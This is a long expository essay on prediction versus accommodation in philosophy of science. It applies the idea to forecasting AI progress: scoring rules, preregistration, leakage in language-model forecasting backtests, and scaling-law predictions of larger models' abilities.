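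Colin Howson and Allan Franklin objected in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism* (1991) that science differs from guessing coin tosses because chemists could read Mendeleev's theory and judge it for themselves, whereas we can't see the coin predictor's method. In their view, the new elements supported the theory because no other plausible theory explained them. Hudson replied in *Howson on Novel Prediction* (2006) that the value of a successful prediction depends on how much people doubted the predictor beforehand. On this view, Mendeleev's success was informative only to chemists who weren't already sure of the periodic table.

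These positions differ less than they seem to. A forecaster's success is most informative when we can't examine the reasoning behind the forecast or can't judge whether it is good. We often can't judge theories of how neural networks acquire abilities, because even experts disagree about which ones are plausible.

Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The reciter and the predictor now seem about equally likely to be right about the 100th toss, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that the important question is whether the parts of a hypothesis are connected, so that evidence for some parts supports the rest. The parts of a random-looking list of tosses aren't connected in this way unless the person who wrote it knows something we don't. Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) rejects Lange's explanation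 but agrees that whether the theory or the evidence came first doesn't matter in itself.

Another reply is that a correct prediction is less impressive when many people were guessing. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, imagines enough computers printing different sequences that one of them is certain to match all 99 tosses. We would learn nothing about that machine's powers from the match. Similarly, if 1,024 people each write down a different sequence for ten tosses, exactly one will get every toss right, and anyone who hears only from that person will greatly overestimate their ability to predict.

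### Howson's urn

Some philosophers went further than Maher and claimed that a fact gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

Howson answers with the example of an urn of black and white balls. You take out every ball, count them, and conclude that, say, 61% are white. The data prove this hypothesis, even though you built it entirely from them. The same is true of a large random sample, except that the conclusion has a margin of error. Benchmarks work the same way. When a model gets 305 of 500 Ledger problems right, we infer that it would get about 61% of similar problems right, give or take four points. This is a good inference whether or not anyone predicted 61% beforehand.

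The philosopher Deborah Mayo has used the average test score of a class to explain where Giere's argument goes wrong. An average calculated from the students' scores is certain to fit them, whatever the scores are. That doesn't mean it would fit even if it were false, because a wrong average does not match the scores. Evidence can therefore support a hypothesis built from it if a false hypothesis would probably have failed to fit.

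Dellsén adds that Giere's rule would have an absurd consequence. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted a hundred results, and someone then revises it to cover one more while keeping the old successes. Under this rule, none of the 101 results would support the revised theory, because it was built to fit them all. The hundred results would still support the original theory, even though it is less accurate.

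The urn example shows that facts can support a theory that was fitted to them, but it is a special case because we already know that the urn contains black and white balls and only the proportion is in question. Theories of AI abilities rarely start from such secure knowledge.

Worrall explains the difference by noting that many theories have a core idea plus some numbers that the core leaves open. For example, scientists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern it makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports that wavelength if light is a wave, but it doesn't support the idea that light is a wave, because the theorist already used it to set the number. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts what happens with a single slit, that supports the wave theory itself. Fresnel's bright spot supported the theory even more, since it followed from the theory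 without anyone fitting a number to it.

### Two curves and a new score

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known data, or accommodation, risks *overfitting*. Data contain random errors, and the theory can end up fitting those errors too.

Suppose five models have scores on a benchmark with 500 questions. Each score has a random error of about two points because the questions are a sample. Before a sixth model comes out, we can fit these scores with a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters, or with a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five.

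| Training compute (operations) | Actual score | Two-parameter line | Five-parameter curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 20% | 20.4% | 20% |
| 10^21 | 27% | 25.7% | 27% |
| 10^22 | 29% | 31.0% | 29% |
| 10^23 | 38% | 36.3% | 38% |
| 10^24 | 41% | 41.6% | 41% |
| 10^25 (new model) | 46% | 46.9% | 0% |

Like Chloe's cubic, the five-parameter curve fits the old scores perfectly, but it predicts that the new model will get every question wrong. The curve bends to fit the random error in each score, and the bends get larger when we extend it. If the fourth model had scored 37% instead of 38%, the line's forecast for the new model would have fallen by half a percentage point, while the curve's would have risen by ten points.

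Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If that is all we know, we have more reason to trust Penny's theory, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the new data. If Annie says only that her curve fits all six scores, we can't tell whether it is overfitted.

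But if we can see both theories, we may be able to check for overfitting directly. One method is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. In the form that Hitchcock and Sober use, a model's score is

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score is better. With random errors of two points, and leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the line gets −1.1 − 2 = −3.1 and the five-parameter curve gets 0 − 5 = −5. So we could have preferred the line before the sixth model came out. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation is a bad method only when people do it without guarding against overfitting.

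Someone could cheat, though, by writing down the five-parameter curve with its fitted numbers already filled in and calling it a model with no adjustable parameters. Its score would then be 0, which beats the line. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that weighing fit against simplicity works only if we had some reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. To know whether we had such a reason, we need to know something about where the model came from, so its history still matters even when we use the formula.

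An exact fit is not always a bad sign either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new data. This is another reason to test a theory on data not used to build it.

### Explaining an AI ability after the fact

People usually start looking for the cause of an AI ability after it has appeared, so most theories about it are accommodations, meaning explanations of a result that was already known. To judge how much the result supports such a theory, we need to know whether it shaped the theory and how many alternatives people tried or would have accepted, as well as which came first.

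Results can support a theory even if they were known before the prediction was made. For example, Du and colleagues' models began to beat chance on MMLU at a loss of about 2.2. If we take that number from the results of the smallest of their three models, those results can't also show that such thresholds are general. But we can use it to predict when the two larger models will improve, and both improve as predicted. The larger models' results are use-novel because we didn't use them to set the threshold, even though they were in the same paper. It's still possible that the researchers noticed the agreement first and chose loss as the variable because of it, which would weaken the support.

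The distractor explanation for U-shaped curves, that medium-sized models fall for a tempting wrong answer, is more flexible. If performance only gets worse with size, someone can say that even the largest model is too small to avoid the distractor. If performance only improves, they can say that the smallest model was already large enough, or that the distractor was weak. The shape of the curve therefore gives the explanation little support. The wrong answers would be a better test. On the "998+109" task, a model that falls for the distractor should add the numbers and answer 1. Mistakes spread over all the digits would be evidence against the explanation.

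We can calculate how much support a theory loses by being flexible. Suppose two theories seem equally likely before Ledger's score of 61% is known. The rigid one implies a score in the sixties. The flexible one has an adjustable number and could equally well produce a score in any of ten ranges, from 0–9% to 90–100%. The result makes the rigid theory ten times as likely as the flexible one. This holds even if the rigid theory's author had already seen the score, as long as it didn't influence the theory. But if the author would have been equally willing to propose a version for the twenties, the eighties or any other range, there were really ten versions, and the advantage disappears.

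Howson points out that a rigid theory can correctly predict a result and still be less likely than a flexible one, if its prior probability was low enough. If the rigid theory had started out 20 times less likely than the flexible one, it would still be only half as likely after the result.

Trying many theories increases the chance that a false one will fit. Mayo describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. Some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If each of 20 false theories independently has a 5% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is 64%. Someone explaining a jump in an AI ability can choose among model size, loss, training data and several metrics, and usually publishes only the combination that worked.

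Many attempts don't discredit a theory if a false one was very unlikely to fit, though. Whewell noted that Kepler worked through nineteen hypotheses about the orbit of Mars before he arrived at the ellipse. If each wrong hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the observations as well as the ellipse did, nineteen attempts would raise the chance of a false success to only about one in 50,000. The chance of a false success is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that a false theory would fit. For predictions, the number of attempts includes other people's. If thousands of people comment on what AI will do next, we learn little about the people who made the few correct predictions.

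Explaining known results has one advantage over predicting them. Dellsén argues that scientists who have publicly committed to a prediction have a motive to manipulate the data that theorists explaining existing data lack. An AI company that predicts its own model's score and also runs the test has this motive, while an outsider who explains the published score does not.

Facts that were available all along can therefore give a retrospective explanation real support. Dev built his explanation about carrying digits to fit the 61% on Ledger, so that score gives it little support. But suppose half of Ledger's 500 problems need carrying, and Dev has never looked at the older models' answers. The best of those models got 40 problems right. If carrying made no difference, about 20 of those 40 should need it. If only two do, the odds against getting so few by chance are more than a billion to one.

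Mill's objection would still apply, because problems that need carrying may also have longer numbers, and length could be why the older models failed. Dev should therefore compare problems of the same length. If the difference remains, his explanation of the older models' failures has strong support. To also support his account of the November model, he should check whether most of its extra correct answers are on problems that need carrying.

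## How can forecasters show that they predicted something and did not rationalise it afterwards?

Suppose someone says that AI will soon do serious science. If an AI system discovers an antibiotic next year, they can say they predicted it. If nothing like that happens for five years, they can say that "soon" meant longer than five years. To get credit for a prediction, a forecaster has to state in advance what result would count and by what date.

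### Rewriting a vague claim

Here is one version of the claim that people could check:

> There is a 60% chance that *Nature* and *Science* will together publish at least ten research articles between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 that credit an AI system with proposing the main hypothesis and designing the experiment that tested it. Retracted articles do not count. A biologist both sides have agreed on will decide doubtful cases.

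The dates replace "soon", and the journals and the number replace "serious". Forecasters call rules like these, written in advance to decide whether a forecast came true, *resolution criteria*. They stop the forecaster from changing what the claim means once the outcome is known. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades old forecasts, says such rules are especially important now that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is becoming a less useful term.

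A forecaster can still choose bad criteria. They should first count how many such articles came out in the past two years, to avoid predicting something that has already happened. A single deadline also makes the result depend heavily on luck, as with the MATH score that arrived on the last possible day. Giving probabilities for several dates and article counts reduces this problem.

Forecasters can give a probability, such as 60%, so that other people can later work out how wrong they were. A claim without one, such as "AI could do serious science by 2028", is compatible with every outcome.

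A dated public record prevents forecasters from misremembering what they said or quietly editing it. Someone who needs secrecy can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the forecast, and reveal the text later. But they could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so forecasters need to publish all their forecasts, including the wrong ones. On 13 December 2024, a writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence registered answers to eleven questions about AI in 2025, and later reported that the forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue.

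Collecting a full list of other people's forecasts is harder. In *2025 in AI predictions*, most of the graded forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI progress, but people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that others notice.

A forecast can also come true without showing any foresight, if a simple rule would have done as well. Forecasters should therefore name a baseline to beat, such as last year's figure or the continuation of a trend. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that the behavioral scientists it studied were never better than simple rules and often worse. The forecaster must also not have copied the baseline. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that language models may have read human forecasts on the same questions, so a model that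 matches the human forecasters may just be repeating them.

### Two forecasters and six questions

There are two common ways to score probabilities. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the surprisal of what happened, −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave it. Both are averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the first and 1 bit on the second.

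Suppose Farah and Greg answer six questions about the invented bookkeeping benchmark, Ledger, and the models tested on it.

| By the end of next year, will... | Farah | Greg | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a model score over 70% on Ledger? | 80% | 99% | Yes |
| a free model score over 60%? | 70% | 99% | Yes |
| the price per problem fall by half? | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| a model score over 95%? | 30% | 5% | No |
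| the owners withdraw the benchmark? | 30% | 1% | No |
| a model pass a national accountancy exam? | 20% | 1% | Yes |
| **Average Brier score** | 0.173 | 0.164 | |
| **Average logarithmic score** | 0.78 bits | 1.14 bits | |

Farah and Greg were both on the right side of 50% five times out of six. Greg has the better Brier score, but his logarithmic score is worse than that of somebody who said 50% every time. Most of his logarithmic penalty comes from the accountancy exam, where his 1% forecast added 6.6 bits, whereas the Brier penalty for one question cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic score makes more sense if being nearly certain and wrong would be disastrous. They should agree on the scoring rule beforehand so that neither can pick the one that makes them the winner.

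With either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. If you think an event has probability p but state q, your expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p.

This no longer holds if you care only about coming first. Paleka and colleagues describe someone in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025, with an election in between that either party might win. Suppose there are 20 questions whose answers all depend on who wins, and each side has an even chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time is certain to score 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly, with full confidence, will score either 0 or 1. The second forecaster's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but that forecaster comes first half the time.

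### How many correct calls are enough?

To check calibration, you group a person's forecasts by probability and see how often the events in each group happened. This takes many forecasts. Suppose the events someone gives a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time. With ten such forecasts, there is a 38% chance that seven or more come true, which would hide the overconfidence. With 200, the chance that at least 140 come true is only about 0.2%.

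Calibration alone is also not enough. If 30% of the questions in a contest usually turn out "yes", a person who answers 30% to all of them will be well calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question.

One correct prediction is weak evidence that a forecaster is skilled. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be an expert, whose confident predictions come true 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The chance that the forecaster is an expert rises from 50% to 64% after one correct prediction, and to over 99% after ten in a row.

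But even an impressive record may be luck if you found the forecaster by looking for impressive records. Suppose 500 people answer 12 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 0.3% chance of getting at least 11 right, so there is about an 80% chance that somebody does. That person can show you a dated, public and complete record with precise criteria. You can test whether they have any skill by giving them 12 new questions, of which a coin-tosser will get about six right.

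### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can express uncertainty about a quantity by giving a range. In November 2024, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He explained in *You should forecast the future of AI* that many people with very confident opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier. For each quantity, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

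Carlini (2025) could not yet grade readers' answers but could show that many were overconfident. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The readers' 90% ranges disagree so much that at most half of them can contain the true figure, whatever it turns out to be. If such ranges were calibrated, about 90% would contain the answer on average across questions. A bad result on one question could be a fluke, but Carlini saw overconfidence on all of them.

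Readers could have guarded against being wrong by answering "0% to 100%". Some instead gave a much narrower range and were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others seem to have been out of date when they put the upper limit for the programming contest below 50%, because Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model could probably have beaten half the participants in some contest when the survey opened.

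A good scoring rule discourages both uselessly wide ranges and overconfident ones. A standard rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and lower scores are better. On the contest question, a range of 0% to 100% always scores 100. A range of 90% to 99% scores 9 if the answer is 95%, but 109 if it is 85%.

The respondents were readers of Carlini's website who chose to take part, so the results may not apply to AI researchers or experienced forecasters.

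### Preregistration

Scientists can make a similar commitment by *preregistering* a study, which means posting their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before collecting or looking at the data. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates two practices that people often confuse. Registering a prediction shows what the researchers expected, and registering an analysis plan stops them from trying one analysis after another until something works. An AI researcher who expects smooth progress on edit distance, for example, could name the models, tasks and metric before running any tests.

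*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and two (8%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so almost half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. Other things also changed around 2000 (approvals of new heart drugs declined, for example), so preregistration may not explain the whole drop.

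The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with similar ones that were not preregistered. The researchers expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group but found neither. The preregistered studies tended to have larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, and this may have hidden some of the benefit. Registered reports are a stricter format in which other scientists review the plan before data collection. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded these, but cite an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers had positive results.

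It is also unclear how much scientists misremember their own predictions. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes a 2026 complaint by Hartmut Blank and colleagues that people have taken this bias for granted. But even if scientists remember perfectly what they expected, readers can't check this without a record.

### Asking experts before the results are out

A researcher's own prediction doesn't show whether the result would have surprised other people. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a huge study of American soldiers and listed the opposite of some of its findings, with explanations that made them sound obvious. For instance, he wrote that soldiers from the countryside had been in better spirits than those from cities because they were more used to hardship. He then told readers that he had reversed the findings. As Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem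 of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* recounts, his point was that readers would have found the real results obvious too.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed systematically collecting predictions of research results before anyone knows the results (*Predict science to improve science*, 2019). They wanted to make it easier to tell what a study had added to existing knowledge and to help journals see the value of studies that find no effect. If most experts expected a programme to work, they learn something new when a study finds that it doesn't. The economists' Social Science Prediction Platform lets researchers post a short survey about an unfinished study, and forecasters answer without seeing one another's predictions.

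In an experiment with lost wallets, economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets containing no money and 66% of those containing about $94. People actually returned 39% and 66%. The predictions show that the economists hadn't expected money to make people more honest, even though it is easy to explain the result afterwards by saying that keeping a lot of money feels more like stealing.

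*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from the platform's first 100 projects. In the 66 projects that had results, forecasters on average overestimated how large the effects would be, but the average forecast was quite informative about which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though experts in a study's own field had no further advantage. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some forecasters did consistently well across studies, which is better evidence of skill than a single success. DellaVigna and Vivalt had asked people to predict these findings beforehand, in a survey called *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*.

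A result that surprises experts may still be unimportant or even wrong. Vivalt wrote in The Conversation that surprise may be a sign of a flawed study. Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science warned in Behavioral Scientist that experts can all agree and be wrong, so science still needs people who ignore the consensus.

AI researchers could easily do more of this. The survey before the announcement of emergent misalignment was a small example.

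### Testing forecasters on the past

A backtest lets people try a forecasting method on hundreds of old questions without waiting years for answers. They can drop a method that does badly even on those. If the method does well, they still have to show that knowledge of the outcomes didn't influence the method, the information it used or the choice of questions. Ruling out this influence has become a serious problem in research on language models as forecasters.

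The choice of questions can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks you to predict whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can know the answer only if it is yes. Similarly, one dataset of questions settled by January 2024 included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have been settled that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could deduce at least 3.8% of the answers in that dataset this way, and at least 10% in another.

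Search engines can leak answers too, even when set to show only pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this with nearly 400 old forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). At least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. A page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One search about North Korean missiles returned a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023.

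El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to forecast 93 events for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.11 with the worst leaks. A researcher who missed the leaks could have concluded that the model was an excellent forecaster.

A model may also have learned the outcomes in training. Researchers have tried telling models to ignore anything they know from after a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models. Without the instruction, the models were much better at "predicting" events from before the end of their training data than later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. Over 98% of the models' written reasoning did not refer to events after the given date, so reading it would not have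 exposed the problem.

But leaked answers may not explain all of that gap. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on events that happened after their training data ended, so the data could not have included the outcomes. Four models still did better on the earlier of these events. Models have more information about the period just before their training ended, and this information becomes less useful for later events. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate skill, recent background knowledge and leaked answers, however many questions the backtest contains.

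Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a forecaster's score a lot. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give 40% to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09. Halving the gap between forecast and outcome cuts the score by three quarters because the Brier score squares that gap.

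To measure leakage, researchers need an outside comparison, such as a similar model that can't have seen the answers. They can also look for a sudden drop in performance at the date the training data ends, since background knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts from other OpenAI models and found such a drop in performance, equal to about 0.08 on the Brier score. They found no significant leakage in the other leading models they tested, but could have missed smaller leaks.

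Other researchers are trying to prevent leakage. *TEMPO* (2026) describes training models to use only information from before a given date, which cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on three prediction tasks. The method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's reasoning into claims and checks when each one could have been known. This second method may miss some leakage, because Li and colleagues' results show that a model can write reasoning that contains no leaked information and still be influenced by what it remembers.

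People who invent methods for forecasting AI have much the same problem. They know how 2023 turned out and can't forget it when they design a method. A backtest is therefore a good way to reject methods, but the ones that pass still need a test on events that haven't happened yet.

### What scorable questions leave out

Many people object that the easiest questions to score are seldom the most important. For example, *Nature* and *Science* could publish ten articles crediting AI while most laboratories carry on as before, or AI could transform science inside companies that publish nothing. Yudkowsky similarly complains that the most important milestones are hard to define even after they have happened. Paleka and colleagues add that contest questions tend to follow competitive forecasters' interests, and that there is little evidence that doing well on them carries over to other kinds of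 forecasting.

A forecaster can ask several questions with different weaknesses. To test the claim that AI is transforming science, the questions might cover journal articles, drugs that reach late-stage trials, and how much laboratories spend on AI compared with staff. The forecaster could be unlucky with any one of these, but most of them should change if the claim is true. The forecaster can also say beforehand how much each result would alter their view of the claim, as Tetlock asked his experts to do.

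Another option is to keep the vague question and appoint judges to answer it. For example, forecasters would predict whether five named scientists will agree in 2029 that AI does serious science. This gets closer to what people care about, though forecasters would partly be predicting the judges' tastes. People can also write a detailed scenario and have it graded later, as happened with *AI 2027*.

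Carlini took the objection seriously enough to ask readers how many of the 30 questions were bad, and regretted capping the answers to one at $3 trillion. But Carlini advised people who disliked the questions to publish falsifiable predictions of their own. That seems right, because although someone who never made a checkable prediction may have understood AI better than everyone who did, other people have no good way to tell them apart from someone who worked it out afterwards.

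## Can the abilities of a larger model be predicted before it is trained?

A leading model costs a lot to train, so its developer would like to know beforehand what it will be able to do. One way is to train much smaller models by the same method, measure them and extrapolate. These forecasts are easy to score because the outcome is a number available within months. But most published tests are backtests on larger models whose results the researchers already had. Only a few tests used predictions finalized before the result existed.

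### From compute to loss, and from loss to scores

The standard method has two steps. Researchers fit a scaling law to the losses of small models and use it to predict the planned model's loss. They then convert this loss into a task score, using a curve fitted to the results of models that already do better than chance on the task.

The scaling law usually has the form

L = a·C^(−b) + c,

where C is the training compute and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose models trained with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. These fit a curve with c = 2, on which the rest of the loss shrinks by 40% with every tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations should then have a loss of about 2.08. But if the middle loss had been 2.61 instead of 2.60, the same formula would give 2.03.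 Extrapolating a thousandfold makes an error of 0.01 almost five times as large.

For the second step, suppose the score on some task follows the S-shaped curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(20(L − 2))).

A loss of 2.08 gives a score of 17%, and a loss of 2.03 gives 35%, so a tiny error in measuring one small model has doubled the forecast. If the steep part of the curve were at a loss of 2.5 instead of 2, the error would hardly matter, because both losses would give a score of nearly 100%. The forecaster also needs a source for the numbers in this curve, and the three small models don't help because they all score less than 0.1%.

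Errors in the first step often come from training the small models badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on withheld results from models with 268 million. At each size, they tried many settings of the hyperparameters, which are training choices such as how much to adjust the model after each batch of text. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they couldn't find a usable law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

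Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster who does the same small amount of tuning at every size will tend to make small models look worse than they are and overestimate the benefit of size. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when people extrapolate the loss.

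Errors in the second step can come from the training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Public models with the same loss also differed in their scores on MMLU and BBH. Average loss counts every token equally, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting punctuation without improving much at algebra.

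In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and new colleagues described another difficulty, which affects multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to other words. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The right option has become five times as likely, but the model now chooses the wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well, and these are much less regular.

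### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used no partial results from GPT-4's run.

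OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It recorded these forecasts before training finished, based only on information from before training started. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For each group it fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

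where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

So these were real predictions, made before anyone had the results. But OpenAI published them together with the results, so outsiders have to take its word for when it made the predictions and whether it made others that failed.

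The forecasts also covered only part of GPT-4's programming ability. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so it was predicting how much better GPT-4 would be at something small models could occasionally do. The average of the logarithms also doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average log pass rate as one that always solves the first and solves the second a quarter of the time, but the first model's average pass rate is 50% and the second's is 62.5%.

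Hindsight Neglect, one of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was a good idea given the odds, regardless of the outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. Wei, Kim and colleagues had already found such reversals in PaLM, so a careful forecaster in 2022 could have allowed for one, though without knowing when it would happen.

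OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation may be hard to repeat. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests a similar formula for pass rates by fitting it to smaller Pythia models and predicting the result of the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The forecasts were useful if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. With only models below that threshold, the errors grew and the formula's fitted constants became unreliable.

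### Predicting abilities that small models barely have

In 2024, two groups tried to predict scores on tasks where weaker models do little better than chance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families instead of training their own. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, roughly an average of all the scores, captured nearly 80% alone. Within each family, this number rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families reached much higher values than others with the same compute.

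Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve from the three numbers to the score on a harder task. Using so many models gave them far more points near the steep part of the curve. They tested the method on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the withheld scores of stronger ones well, and much better than curves based on compute. The method also predicted GPT-4's withheld scores on two benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, but this was a small test because so few models were held out.

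They also made a forecast, publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them in September against 20 models released since, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted performance well on the emergent tasks but were somewhat off on mathematics problems that models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

This is one of the few tests in which the results were unknown when researchers fixed the formula. But to use the formula, Ruan and colleagues needed the new models' scores on the standard benchmarks. It predicts some of a model's abilities from others, which can save a lot of testing but requires the model to exist. To forecast a planned model's abilities, a developer would first have to extrapolate the standard scores from compute, which adds another source of error.

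Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked when a family of models would start to beat chance at a task, given only models that could not do it yet. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of the task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, that is, in a weaker model. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They fitted the threshold as

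E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which the ability appears and D is the number of examples. By extending this curve down to the handful of examples that people normally put in a prompt, they could estimate the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

The researchers made their predictions using saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked them against withheld results from models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. For MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the threshold using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. For the other two benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half.

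An error of 0.1 isn't negligible here. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Llama 2 models almost always failed, they estimated that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the largest model. They calculated that this would require going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They were predicting a result nobody had yet observed, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check it on.

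### How often scores follow a simple curve

The successes so far involve tasks that researchers chose, so it is unclear how typical they are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for the 46 tasks in an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much from model to model, or showed no trend.

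This 39% comes from curves fitted with all the results available, so forecasts might have succeeded on a smaller share of tasks. But some of the failures depended on the experimental setup. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but a clearer trend in another group that covered a wider range of losses. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options.

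Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When the researchers measured loss on web text, the RedPajama models seemed to score better on a question-answering task at a given loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed better, even though the task scores were the same.

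One response is to skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to compute with

−log Q = A / C^α,

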